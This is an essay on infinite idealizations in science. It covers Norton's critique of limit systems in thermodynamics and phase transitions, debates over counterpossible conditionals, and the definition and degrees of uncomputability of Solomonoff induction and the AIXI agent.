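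Norton's version leaves one gap. For an engine running through a full cycle, we can divide each bit of heat it takes in by the temperature at which it enters, count heat given off as negative, and add up the results. The total can't be more than zero. For a real cycle it should be strictly less than zero, but Norton admits in a footnote that he doesn't see how to derive this from his analysis.

### Replies about reversible processes

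Valente (2019), in *On the Paradox of Reversible Processes in Thermodynamics*, points out that the contradiction depends on how we take the limit. Norton keeps the heat fixed at 100 units as the temperature difference shrinks. If the heat shrinks too, the limit is two bodies at the same temperature that exchange no heat, which is consistent. Norton mentions this static system himself, so part of the dispute is about which limit should be called a reversible process.

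Valente prefers an answer that the physicist Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa gave in 1956. She treated a reversible process as a line on a graph of equilibrium states, such as a graph of pressure against volume, and called it a quasi-process. One can add up heat and work along the line, but it is a mathematical object, and no physical process takes place along it. She used "quasi-static process" for a real process that goes in small steps from one equilibrium to the next, during which the system never departs from equilibrium by more than we could perceive.

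Valente also objects that orthodox thermodynamics provides no way to express how close Norton's real processes come to equilibrium, because its mathematics describes only systems in equilibrium. This is true of the mathematics, but it isn't obvious how much it matters. Norton measures closeness by the driving forces, and people can measure a temperature difference between two bodies even if the pair isn't in equilibrium.

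Norton objects in turn to Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa that a body cooling towards the temperature of its surroundings gets ever closer without reaching it, so not even one of her small steps would ever finish. Valente answers that the remaining difference soon becomes too small to detect. The two accounts now differ little, as Valente grants. In both, no process transfers heat without a temperature difference.

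Another reply, *Reversible Processes in Classical Thermodynamics* (2025), objects that the word "approximation" doesn't suit a theory whose equations are exact, because in mathematics the word goes with the "approximately equal" sign. I think the ellipsoid example answers this objection.

The limit of the ratios is exactly 3π/4, though the ratio of any particular ellipsoid is only approximately 3π/4. An equation about entropy can likewise be exactly true of the values that real processes approach.

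### Redundant at best

Norton's general argument is that physicists can do without limit systems because they have the approximation before they introduce one. Suppose a physicist wants to know about a litre of gas. She treats it as one of a sequence of larger and larger systems and works out the value that each property approaches. Those values are her approximation. Only then does she introduce a system with infinitely many molecules. If its properties match those values, she learns nothing new from it. If they don't match, it misdescribes the litre of gas and she has to discard it. If nobody has checked, she is taking a risk for no gain. "Mere dispensability is the best case," Norton writes. He thinks physicists usually haven't checked when they study phase transitions such as boiling, where some philosophers consider the infinite system essential.

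van Wierst (2018), in *Paradoxes of the Applied Infinite*, asks whether such puzzles come from physics at all, or from the completed infinities that modern mathematics takes for granted. A limit property doesn't need a completed infinity. The capsule's ratio exceeds 2 by (4/3)/(a + 4/3), so it is within 0.01 of 2 whenever a is more than 132. That is a statement about finite capsules, and it contains everything that the infinite cylinder could have told us about them, plus the size of the error.

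In practice, though, people often start with the simplified system. They get gt for a falling body by leaving out the air, without first solving the harder equation and simplifying the answer, and they get 2 for a long capsule by picturing a cylinder. Lanford similarly defended infinite systems as the only precise way to remove the unimportant complications caused by a system's edges. Giving up the limit system can therefore be quite inconvenient, but we lose no justification by doing so, because we can trust the shortcut only if the finite systems approach the answer it gives. Lanford seems to have agreed, since he regarded infinite systems as approximations to large finite ones and not the reverse.

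Starting from real processes can also reveal that there is no limit to approach. Molecules jostle at random, which in a very small system can undo a process as easily as complete it. Norton calculates that the odds of finding an isolated system in its final state rather than its initial one are exp(ΔS/k) to 1, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For a 95% chance of success, the process must create about 3k of entropy. That amount is negligible in a steam engine, but a molecule-sized machine can't avoid it by running more slowly. Someone who started from the ideal reversible process could easily miss this requirement.

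### Repairing the infinite system

Mathematical physicists deal with the misbehaviour of infinite systems by adding conditions. For the row of springs, it is enough to require some maximum distance and speed that no mass ever exceeds. A row that starts at rest must then stay at rest.

Norton calls this a kind of reverse engineering, because theorists know how finite systems behave and restrict the infinite ones until they behave the same way. He also finds Lanford's reason for using infinite systems somewhat ironic, because the edge of a finite system is what keeps disturbances from coming in from infinity.

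The condition on the springs is less arbitrary than this makes it sound. In the self-starting motion, some masses far along the row move farther than any given distance, and no real spring would keep obeying the same simple law when stretched that far. The condition also excludes every self-starting motion, including those nobody has thought of. So the repair works for this problem, but Norton still wonders what other unwanted behaviour remains unblocked, and a condition that restores determinism doesn't guarantee anything else. We also learned from the finite rows that the infinite row needed repair. A repaired infinite row may be a good idealization, but it is still redundant in Norton's sense.

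### When only the ideal is available

The advice to keep the approximation assumes that an approximation exists. Chua (2025), in *Not Quite Killing It*, accepts Norton's treatment of reversible processes and thinks these processes are harmless because thermodynamics never needs their exact properties. Chua then describes a case that looks similar but may not be.

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking argued that black holes give off radiation. The energy has to come from somewhere, so a black hole should lose mass and eventually evaporate. But this argument relies on the conservation of energy across a whole spacetime, which general relativity doesn't guarantee. It holds if the spacetime doesn't change over time, but a spacetime with an evaporating black hole does. Hawking dealt with this by treating the shrinking black hole as a sequence of unchanging ones. He considered this reasonable as long as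 the black hole is much heavier than a hundred-thousandth of a gram, because it then changes very little in the time light takes to cross it.

This closely resembles treating a slow transfer of heat as a sequence of equilibrium states. With the heat, we can calculate the error at each stage, and it falls from 1.11 to 0.101 to 0.001. But Chua argues that nobody has yet found a suitable measure of how close a changing spacetime comes to conserving its total energy, so nobody can show that the error shrinks as the change slows down. Physicists can also define a total energy by assuming that spacetime becomes flat far away from the black hole, but Chua finds that a suitable measure is missing there too.

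Chua doesn't deny that black holes evaporate, and other arguments support this. But if Chua is right about this argument, physicists can't use an approximation instead of the ideal, because they don't have one yet.

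## The view that an impossible limit can still explain and inform

Norton's advice to drop the limit system is hardest to accept for phase transitions, such as boiling and melting, because the standard definition of a phase transition applies only to infinite systems. Some philosophers think the infinite limit explains something about these transitions that no description of a finite system could.

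### Why boiling seems to need infinitely many molecules

Physicists calculate how a substance responds to heat from its partition function, Z. They list every state the substance could be in, work out exp(−E/kT) for each one, where E is the state's energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, and add up the results:

Z = Σ exp(−E/kT)

The free energy is −kT ln Z, and the energy, the heat capacity and much else follow from how it changes with temperature.

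Each term in the sum changes smoothly with temperature, so if there are finitely many terms, the sum is smooth too. Its logarithm is also smooth, because every term is positive and the sum is therefore never zero. "Smooth" here means analytic, so the graph has no jumps or corners, and a power series describes it exactly near every point. But melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer, so a graph of its energy against temperature should have a vertical jump, which a finite sum of smooth terms can't produce.

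It can come very close, as a made-up crystal of N particles shows. Suppose the crystal is either entirely solid, with no energy and only one possible arrangement, or entirely liquid, with one unit of energy per particle and eᴺ possible arrangements, where e is about 2.718. If we choose units in which k is 1, then

Z = 1 + exp(N(1 − 1/T))

and the average energy per particle is the second term divided by Z. The crystal melts around a temperature of 1.

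| Particles | Energy at T = 0.99 | Energy at T = 1 | Energy at T = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.267 | 0.5 | 0.729 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |
| Value approached | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With 10²³ particles, about the number of molecules in three grams of water, the energy rises from 1% to 99% of its full value over a temperature range of less than one part in 10²². The rise is continuous, although no thermometer could distinguish it from a jump.

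Physicists who define a phase transition by the jump therefore conclude that finite systems have no phase transitions. *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, quotes the physicist Leo Kadanoff: "The existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system." Ruelle gives this as his reason for studying infinite systems.

The philosopher Craig Callender turned this into a paradox of four claims that can't all be true: a kettle contains finitely many molecules, the water in it boils, boiling is a phase transition, and only infinite systems have phase transitions.

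### Batterman's argument

A limit is singular if what happens at the limit differs in kind from what happens as it is approached. A simple example is the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 as ε shrinks to zero. When ε is 0.01, the equation has two solutions, about 0.99 and −101. As ε shrinks, the first approaches 1 and the second goes to minus infinity. When ε is zero, the equation becomes x − 1 = 0, which has only one solution. The crystal's limit is also singular, because the infinite crystal's energy graph has a break that no finite crystal's graph has.

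Batterman (2004) argues in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* that the singular limit prevents thermodynamics from being reduced to the statistics of molecules at critical points. As a fluid warms towards its critical point, the difference in density between the liquid and the gas shrinks to zero in proportion to a power of the difference between the fluid's temperature and the critical temperature. The power is about one third for fluids with quite different molecules, and the magnetism of some magnets fades in the same way. Physicists call this agreement universality. Someone who followed every molecule of one fluid might get the right power for that fluid without learning why the others share it.

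Physicists explain the agreement by renormalization. They group the particles into blocks, for instance cubes two particles wide, treat each block as a single particle with adjusted forces, and then group the blocks in the same way. At the critical temperature, systems that began with different forces become more alike at each step. They all approach the same fixed point, a description that further grouping leaves unchanged. Each step reduces the number of particles to an eighth, so only an infinite system could be grouped this way forever.

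Batterman makes a similar argument about a drop of liquid breaking off in a later paper, *Idealization and modeling* (2008). If we treat the liquid as continuous, its neck thins to nothing at a definite moment, whereas a real neck ends up as a few molecules. Researchers can simulate those molecules, but Batterman argues that the simulations don't give a full understanding of the break, and he calls the continuous idealization "explanatorily ineliminable".

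### A square well with rounded corners

Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, resolves the paradox by rejecting the definition of a phase transition. He thinks physicists have taken the concepts of thermodynamics, including this one, too literally. If a phase transition is instead a change too steep for anyone to distinguish from a jump, then the water in a kettle can undergo one.

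Butterfield's slogan for the same idea is "emergence before the limit". Norton illustrates it with a particle that produces a potential well, a dip in energy that can trap other particles. At a distance x from the centre, the height of the well is

f(x) = (x/L)²ⁿ

where L is a fixed length and n is a whole number. This function is analytic for every n. Just inside the edge, at 0.9L, its value is 0.81 when n is 1, 0.12 when n is 10, and less than a billionth when n is 100. Just outside, at 1.1L, the corresponding values are 1.21, 6.7 and about 190 million. As n grows, the function approaches a square well, which is zero inside, infinite outside and exactly 1 at the edge. The square well is not analytic, but we can calculate it from finite values of n alone. When n is 10²³, it describes the well almost perfectly, although no particle has an infinite n.

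Norton adds that a truly discontinuous transition in a kettle would refute the theory that matter consists of atoms, because a finite number of atoms can't produce one. Experiments support him here. The physicist Michael Fisher pointed out that in small samples the sharp peak in the heat capacity is visibly rounded.

This deals with the jump, but Batterman's argument also relies on the fixed point. Norton replies that renormalization works only for finite systems. Grouping the particles mustn't change the total free energy, so physicists require Z to be the same before and after, and work out from this how the other quantities change. For a uniform system, Z is roughly a product of equal factors, one for each particle. With infinitely many particles it is therefore zero or infinity, and the requirement becomes useless. According to Norton, physicists add fixed points with infinitely many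 particles only to complete a diagram, and the properties they assign to these points are limit properties of finite systems.

If each step leaves an eighth of the particles, a system of 10²³ particles allows about 25 steps. If each step also halves the remaining difference between two fluids at their critical temperatures, 25 steps reduce that difference to about one 30-millionth of its original size. This would explain, without assuming an infinite fluid, why the two fluids behave almost identically, and it would show how much they still differ.

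Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) develop this approach in *Becoming large, becoming infinite*. They use renormalization and the theory of how a system's behaviour depends on its size to define a large finite system, and they treat its phase transitions as "incipient singularities". Palacios argues that phase transitions are compatible with reducing thermodynamics to statistical physics even when they are continuous, as at a critical point, where physicists take two infinite limits.

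### What is still in dispute

The two sides hardly disagree about what happens in a kettle, but they do disagree about what it takes to explain it. A supporter of Batterman can accept the 25 steps and still say that we understand them only because we know about the fixed point they lead towards. A supporter of Norton can answer that it is enough to know that the differences shrink. It isn't clear what evidence could settle this, because the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Fletcher and colleagues list several related questions as open, including how experiments on finite samples can confirm a theory about infinite ones.

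The dispute matters less than it might seem for deciding when to trust an ideal. An infinite fluid could hardly explain why real fluids agree if large real fluids didn't behave like it. Fraser summarizes Butterfield, Norton, and Callender and Menon as replying that the infinite limit succeeds because of features that infinite systems share with large finite ones. So even if the limit is indispensable for understanding, someone still has to show that finite systems approach it in the relevant respect. The made-up crystal approaches its limit in its energy at any chosen temperature, but not in whether its energy graph has a break.

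### Conditions that could not be true

Physicists can usually describe an infinite crystal without contradiction. People also reason from conditions that could not hold under any laws of nature, and philosophers disagree about what such reasoning can establish.

The standard account of "if it were so" statements comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. To judge whether a kettle would have cracked if it had been empty, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which it was empty, and check whether it cracks in all of them. If the condition is impossible, there are no such worlds to check, so the statement counts as true. Lewis commented on such conditions, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, compares such a statement to the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which counts as true when the office contains no zebras.

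Not every impossible ideal has this problem. Kocurek sets aside conditions that only break the laws of physics, such as something travelling faster than light, because philosophers usually allow that the laws could have been different. A frictionless plane is probably possible in this sense. Conditions that contradict logic or mathematics are impossible even in this sense, and many philosophers say the same of conditions that contradict what a thing essentially is, such as water not being H₂O.

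In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson defends the standard account partly because it follows from a simple principle: if A could not be true without B being true, then B would be true if A were. An impossible A can't be true at all, so it can't be true without B, whatever B is.

Williamson also denies that this makes the statements uninformative. On the standard account, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. But Andrew Wiles couldn't have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this conditional, because mathematicians must already have grounds for accepting each step in a proof.

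### One impossible program and two conclusions

Jenny's two examples are a harder test for the standard account. They concern a program that decides the validity problem, which is to determine whether a formula of logic is true however we interpret its symbols.

Such a program would also let us decide the halting problem. For any program and input, we can mechanically write a formula that amounts to "if a machine follows these instructions from this starting point, it eventually stops". The formula is valid exactly when the program stops on that input, so deciding whether the formula is valid also decides whether the program stops.

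Computer scientists make this precise with an oracle machine, an ordinary computer with an extra port for a device that holds all the right answers to one problem. With a device for the validity problem, the machine can decide the halting problem by translating each question into one about validity and looking up the answer.

Arithmetical truth would still be undecidable with a validity device. Alan Turing's argument about ordinary programs supposes that one of them decides the halting problem. We could then use it to build another program that stops exactly when the first one answers that it won't, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that no machine with a validity device can decide which machines of its own kind stop. We can translate any claim that one of these machines stops into a statement about whole numbers, so if the device were enough to decide arithmetical truth,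 it would also be enough to decide which of them stop, which is impossible.

Mathematicians use the conditional about halting to learn about real programs. They combine it with the fact that no program decides the halting problem, and conclude that no program decides the validity problem either.

Jenny argues that this branch of mathematics, relative computability theory, would lose its subject matter if all such conditionals were trivially true. The theory sorts undecidable problems by which of them would become decidable if another one were. On the standard account, all of them would, whichever problem was chosen. Jenny thinks that philosophers should give up their theory of conditionals rather than declare an established science empty.

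Jenny argues against the possible reply that mathematicians are only stating what necessarily follows from what. A statement of that kind would stay true if we added a further condition, but these conditionals can become false. For example, it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still not be, but this becomes false if we also suppose that arithmetical truth is decidable.

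In *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Dohrn defends a way to keep both the mathematics and the standard account. On this view, we accept a conditional if there is an argument from its condition to its conclusion that doesn't depend on whether the condition is possible. There is such an argument for validity and halting, because the translation exists whether or not any program decides either problem, but there is none for arithmetical truth. Mathematicians can therefore sort the problems correctly by their intuitions about the conditionals, even if all the conditionals are true.

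Dohrn is undecided about which theory of conditionals is right. We can use ideals without deciding, because both sides accept the facts about which translations exist, and the proofs rely on those facts.

### Diamond, water and the Bohr atom

The philosopher Peter Tan argued in 2019 that the natural sciences also depend on counterpossibles that aren't true merely because their antecedents are impossible. Dohrn quotes one of his examples, that diamond would have conducted electricity better if its atoms had not shared electrons in covalent bonds. The bonds explain why diamond conducts so poorly, but nothing without them would be diamond.

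Dohrn suggests talking about the matter that makes up the diamond instead of the diamond itself. If someone had undone the bonds in a piece of matter that is now diamond, that matter would have conducted better. It would no longer have been diamond, but this condition seems possible, and the explanation is no worse. This reply seems right to me for diamond, though Dohrn doesn't claim that every example has such a substitute.

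Engineers treat water as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. In Tan's second example, two models of waves hitting a rough surface both do this but assign the water different viscosities, and the first matches the observed waves better. Tan thinks scientists would then accept that water would behave as the first model predicts if it were continuous, and reject the same claim about the second model.

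Hicks (2022), in *Counterparts and Counterpossibles*, sides with Tan and explains how such claims could be informative without impossible worlds. On his account, we consider a possible world that contains a continuous fluid and let that fluid stand in for water because it behaves similarly. Hicks also points out that we learn what friction does in the real world by considering how things would move without it, even if nobody could remove it completely.

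But the fluid can stand in for water only if the two behave similarly, and we have to study water to find that out. Dohrn makes the related objection that to learn about real planets from what they would do if they were points, we also need the premise that real planets move in much the same way. Once we have that premise, we can describe the orbits of a set of points, say that the planets' orbits are similar, and leave out the conditional.

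Tan's example from superseded science works differently, because it doesn't require the model to resemble anything real. If Bohr's theory of the atom were true, an electron in its lowest state would have a certain angular momentum. Experiments show that it doesn't, so the theory is false. Dohrn shows that this reasoning is sound even if the first step is true only because Bohr's theory is impossible. If the theory were actually true, it would be possible, and the prediction would have to hold. A model of an impossible thing can therefore help to refute a theory.

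### Asking biologists about fractions of rabbits

Most of these examples come from philosophers, who had little evidence of how scientists would judge them. In *Counterpossibles in science: an experimental study*, McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023) surveyed 86 biologists, half of whom had doctorates, about two such statements. They sent the survey to biologists at universities and shared it on social media.

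The survey began with the logistic equation, which ecologists use for populations with limited resources:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is their rate of growth and K is the carrying capacity, the number the habitat can support. The equation treats N as continuous, so it allows fractions of a rabbit. The researchers explained the difference between breaking the laws of nature and being impossible in the strictest sense, and asked which applied to fractional rabbits. Then they asked whether two statements were true:

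- If some population of rabbits satisfied the equation's assumptions, its size would eventually equal the carrying capacity.
- If some population of rabbits satisfied them, it would eventually go extinct.

Of the 76 people who judged the first statement, 51 called it true, and of the 68 who judged the second, 54 called it false. They mostly explained their answers by what follows from the equation, and nobody who called a statement true said it was true because its condition was impossible. The researchers also found no significant link between people's answers about extinction and whether they considered fractional rabbits possible (p = 0.33).

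This is good evidence that biologists don't reason as though anything follows from an impossible condition, but weaker evidence that their views on possibility make no difference. Of the 69 people who gave a view, 35 thought fractional rabbits were possible in the widest sense, so for them the statements weren't counterpossibles. Only 29 thought such rabbits impossible in both senses, and a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed in groups this small. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order.

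Some of the answers that the researchers count as mistakes are correct. Many of the 25 people who rejected the first statement explained that the population approaches the carrying capacity without reaching it, or that it fluctuates around it. The first explanation is right. If r is 1, K is 100 and the population starts at 10, N is 99.96 after 10 units of time and 99.9997 after 15, but it never equals 100. People with doctorates were more likely to reject the statement, and the researchers wonder whether these respondents were "overthinking" it. If anything, these answers are further evidence that biologists judge such statements by the mathematics.

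The experiment doesn't refute the standard account, because that account is about which statements are true, not how people judge them. Williamson thinks we use a rule of thumb, which is to reject "if A were true, B would be false" once we accept "if A were true, B would be true". This works whenever A is possible and misleads us when it isn't. Berto, French and colleagues defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are false. Kocurek reports one of their counterexamples, that if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining, and it would also not be raining. Both halves sound true, although the rule should make us reject one of them. Williamson replies that we sometimes override the rule. Kocurek notes that this makes Williamson's explanation hard to test.

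McLoone and colleagues accept that the biologists may have used Williamson's rule. They deny that the rule misled the biologists, since correct mathematical reasoning is not an error.

### From the conditional to the real thing

Whichever account is right, we can learn from a model of something impossible what would follow from a feature, what would not, and which assumptions a conclusion needs. For example, we can learn this from proofs about AIXI, which is in effect an agent with an impossible computer. None of these findings implies that anything real comes close to the model.

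Coming close to the impossible condition also doesn't guarantee coming close to the conclusion. An ordinary program can translate halting questions into validity questions, so the translation is still usable with a program that decides validity for only some formulas. But a real program that gave the right answer for 99% of the formulas up to some length, and no answer for the rest, might not settle a single halting question, because the translated formulas could all be in the other 1%.

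A conclusion that is correct for a model can be false of its target, as the rabbit example shows. According to the logistic equation, a population that starts above zero never dies out, so the biologists were right to reject the statement about extinction. Yet several of them pointed out that all real populations eventually go extinct. A few bad seasons or a run of chance deaths can wipe out a small colony, and the equation includes neither. Ecologists have to study real rabbits to find out how large a colony must be for the equation to describe it well, and for how long the description will hold.

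## How AIXI is defined and how closely a computer can approach it

AIXI has two parts, a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction and a rule that uses the predictions to choose actions.

### Predicting with a mixture

Suppose that zeros and ones arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor has to say how likely a 1 is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, starts with a simple method, the Bayesian mixture. We take a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability μᵢ(x) to every finite string of bits x. We give each hypothesis a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture's probability for x is then

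ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

and its probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

For example, a mixture could give "every bit is 1" a weight of 1/2, "1 and 0 alternate" a weight of 1/4, and "each bit is a fair coin toss" a weight of 1/4. If the bits alternate, beginning with 1, the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of 88%. It gives the 0 that follows only 36%, because "every bit is 1" still has the most weight. That 0 rules out "every bit is 1", and the mixture gives the next three bits probabilities of 90%, 94% and 97%.

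This works for any pattern on the list. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is always at least wᵢμᵢ(x). If hypothesis i predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, μᵢ(x) stays at 1 however long x grows, and ξ(x) never falls below wᵢ. But ξ(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the mixture assigned to the successive bits of x. Each bit that was assigned a probability of at most 50% cuts this product at least in half. If wᵢ is 1/1,024, the infinite sequence can contain at most ten such bits. The product can stay above a fixed positive number only if its factors approach 1, so the mixture eventually predicts each bit with near certainty.

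We can expand the list to include every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can compute. There are infinitely many programs, but we can number them, so each hypothesis can have a positive weight. This mixture eventually predicts every sequence that a program can generate, such as the binary digits of π. If the bits involve chance, its predictions converge to the correct probabilities, as long as those are computable.

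### Putnam's diagonal argument

No program can do the same, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to make induction a branch of logic. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

For any program that predicts bits, we can construct a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. We choose each bit by running the program on the bits so far and picking a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 50%. There is always at least one, since the two probabilities add up to 1. The sequence is computable because we generate it by running a program and following a simple rule.

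We can try this on Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, so we can choose either bit, and we choose 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so we choose 0. It then returns to 1/2, and we choose 1 again. Continuing this way produces 101010…, a sequence that the mixture of three hypotheses had nearly learned to predict by the third bit. Defeating a more sophisticated program takes a more complicated sequence, but such a sequence exists for every program.

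The mixture over all computable hypotheses learns every computable sequence, so it can't be a program. We could carry out its sums if we had a list of exactly the right hypotheses, but no program can produce that list. This is because some programs get stuck partway and never give the next probability, and no general method can tell which ones will.

### Solomonoff's mixture

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, keeps the programs that get stuck. Imagine tossing a coin to produce random bits and feeding them to a universal computer, one that can run any program, as if they were a program. The probability that its output begins with x is

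M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. (If a program already prints x, we don't count it again with extra bits at the end.) A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short programs dominate.

Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that no algorithm can filter these programs out. Some researchers treat the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

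The mixture also learns fast, measured in observations rather than computing time. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, cite a bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978. It applies to the squared error in the predicted probability of a 1, summed over every step of the infinite sequence. The expected total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 350.

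### Guesses that settle without saying so

"Uncomputable" covers several degrees of difficulty. A number is computable if a program can find it to any requested accuracy and then stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can print guesses that never decrease and that converge to it. It is limit-computable if a program can print guesses that converge to it, even if they sometimes decrease. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the accuracy in this last case as "arbitrary but unknown".

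The halting problem, for example, is limit-computable. A computer can guess whether a program will ever stop by running it and answering "no", then changing the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program, but while it is still "no", the procedure doesn't show whether it is final.

M(x) is lower semicomputable. We can run all programs in turns, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−|p|) whenever another program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, so it is always a lower bound on M(x). It gives no useful upper bound, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x.

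To predict the next bit, we divide one such total by another, and the result can rise or fall as we find more programs. Suppose the totals so far are 0.10 for x1 and 0.20 for x, so our guess for the probability of a 1 is 0.5. If we then find a program of weight 0.05 that prints x followed by 0, the guess drops to 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. If we next find a program of the same weight that prints x followed by 1, the guess returns to 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. Sterkenburg points out that a later guess need not be more accurate than an earlier one.

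### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, turned this predictor into an agent. In each cycle the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. Each hypothesis ν is now an environment, which gives probabilities for the percepts that would follow any series of actions. The mixture is

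ξ(e₁…e_k | a₁…a_k) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e₁…e_k | a₁…a_k)

with weights w(ν) that halve for every extra bit in the shortest program for ν. If h is the history of everything before cycle t, AIXI's action in cycle t is

a_t = arg max_{a_t} lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} Σ_{k=t…m} γ(k) r_k ξ(e_t…e_k | h, a_t…a_k)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the mixture's probability of receiving percepts e_t to e_k after the history h, if the agent takes actions a_t to a_k. The reward in cycle k is r_k, and γ(k) discounts later rewards so that even an infinite series of them has a finite total. Each sum over e covers every percept the agent might receive in that cycle. Each "max" means that the agent picks the best action given what it has seen by then. The number of cycles ahead included in the calculation is m, which grows without limit. The "arg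 max" gives the action a_t that leads to the highest total.

Alternating between sums and maxima lets the rule account for the value of information. Suppose an agent has two levers and two pulls remaining, which count equally. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the mixture assigns the first possibility a probability of 0.4. For a single pull, the left lever is better. With two pulls, starting on the left is worth at most 1. Starting on the right gives a 0.4 chance of two rewards of 1 and a 0.6 chance of nothing followed by a switch to the left lever for 0.5, for an expected total of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The rule therefore chooses the right lever, although it contains no instruction to explore.

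AIXI chooses the actions that are best according to the mixture, which may not be the best in its actual environment. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour but generally doesn't learn what would have followed from actions it doesn't take.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this with an argument much like Putnam's. Suppose some program always chose the same actions as AIXI. Someone could then write an environment that contains a copy of the program. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else.

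AIXI never departs from the copy, so it never earns anything. The environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. Its predictions are always right, so its weight never falls below w. Meanwhile AIXI learns that its own behaviour earns nothing, and the reward it expects shrinks towards zero, eventually falling below w. (Expected reward is scaled so that a reward of 1 forever counts as 1.) But departing from the copy would have an expected reward of at least w, because it would earn 1 forever with at least that probability. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the copy always does what AIXI does.

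The proof works for every choice of universal computer.

### Two actions that are equally good

Leike and Hutter then ask whether AIXI is at least limit-computable. They think an ideal agent has to be, since a model that ordinary computers can't approach would be useless as a guide to building anything. The value of each action, meaning the discounted reward AIXI expects after taking it, is limit-computable. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) had said that the actions are too, because a program could produce outputs that eventually converge to AIXI's action, though "we can never be sure whether we have already reached it".

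This fails if two actions are exactly equally good. Suppose the left and right levers both have a true value of 0.6, and a program's estimates develop like this (the numbers are made up):

| Steps of computing | Left | Right | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.52 | 0.55 | Right |
| A million | 0.604 | 0.597 | Left |
| A billion | 0.5998 | 0.6001 | Right |
| A trillion | 0.60002 | 0.59999 | Left |

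Both estimates converge, but if the true values are equal, which estimate is higher can keep changing forever. If the true values differed by 0.001, the order would be final once both errors were below 0.0005. A rule such as "choose left if they are equal" doesn't help, because the program would first have to find out that the values are equal, and closer estimates can never show this.

It doesn't matter which lever the agent pulls. The problem disappears if we require only an epsilon-optimal agent, whose expected reward is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. One simple method is to keep the current choice until another action's estimate is more than 0.01 higher. In the example, the program first chooses right and never switches, because left's estimate is never more than 0.007 higher. In general, the estimates eventually change too little to cause a switch, and the program settles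 on an action at most 0.01 worse than the best. Small losses can add up over successive cycles, so the margin should shrink. If it halves each cycle, the total loss is less than twice the first margin.

Leike and Hutter use a slightly different method to prove that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable. They also show that ε can shrink to zero over time, in which case the agent's expected reward converges to the best possible.

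### Levels of uncomputability

Mathematicians rank problems like these in the arithmetical hierarchy. Problems at the first level are computable. A problem at the second level becomes computable if we have a device that answers every halting question about ordinary programs, and these turn out to be exactly the limit-computable problems. For the third level, the device must also answer halting questions about machines that contain the first device, and so on. Leike and Hutter prove that the following levels are always enough:

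| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent for a known computable environment | 2 (limit-computable) | 1 (computable) |
| AIXI | 3 | 2 (limit-computable) |
| AIXI by an older definition | 4 | 3 |

The older definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end, which gives strange results. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01, followed by an endless future without rewards. Under the older definition, the agent chooses 0.01. Under the formula above, it chooses 1, because every reward received before the end counts.

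The first row shows that uncertainty about the environment causes most of the difficulty. If the agent knows a computable environment that never ends, and each cycle's reward counts half as much as the one before, then rewards after the next ten cycles carry less than a thousandth of the total weight. A program can ignore them with a known limit on the loss. The computation is still large, because two actions and two percepts per cycle allow about a million possible sequences over ten cycles.

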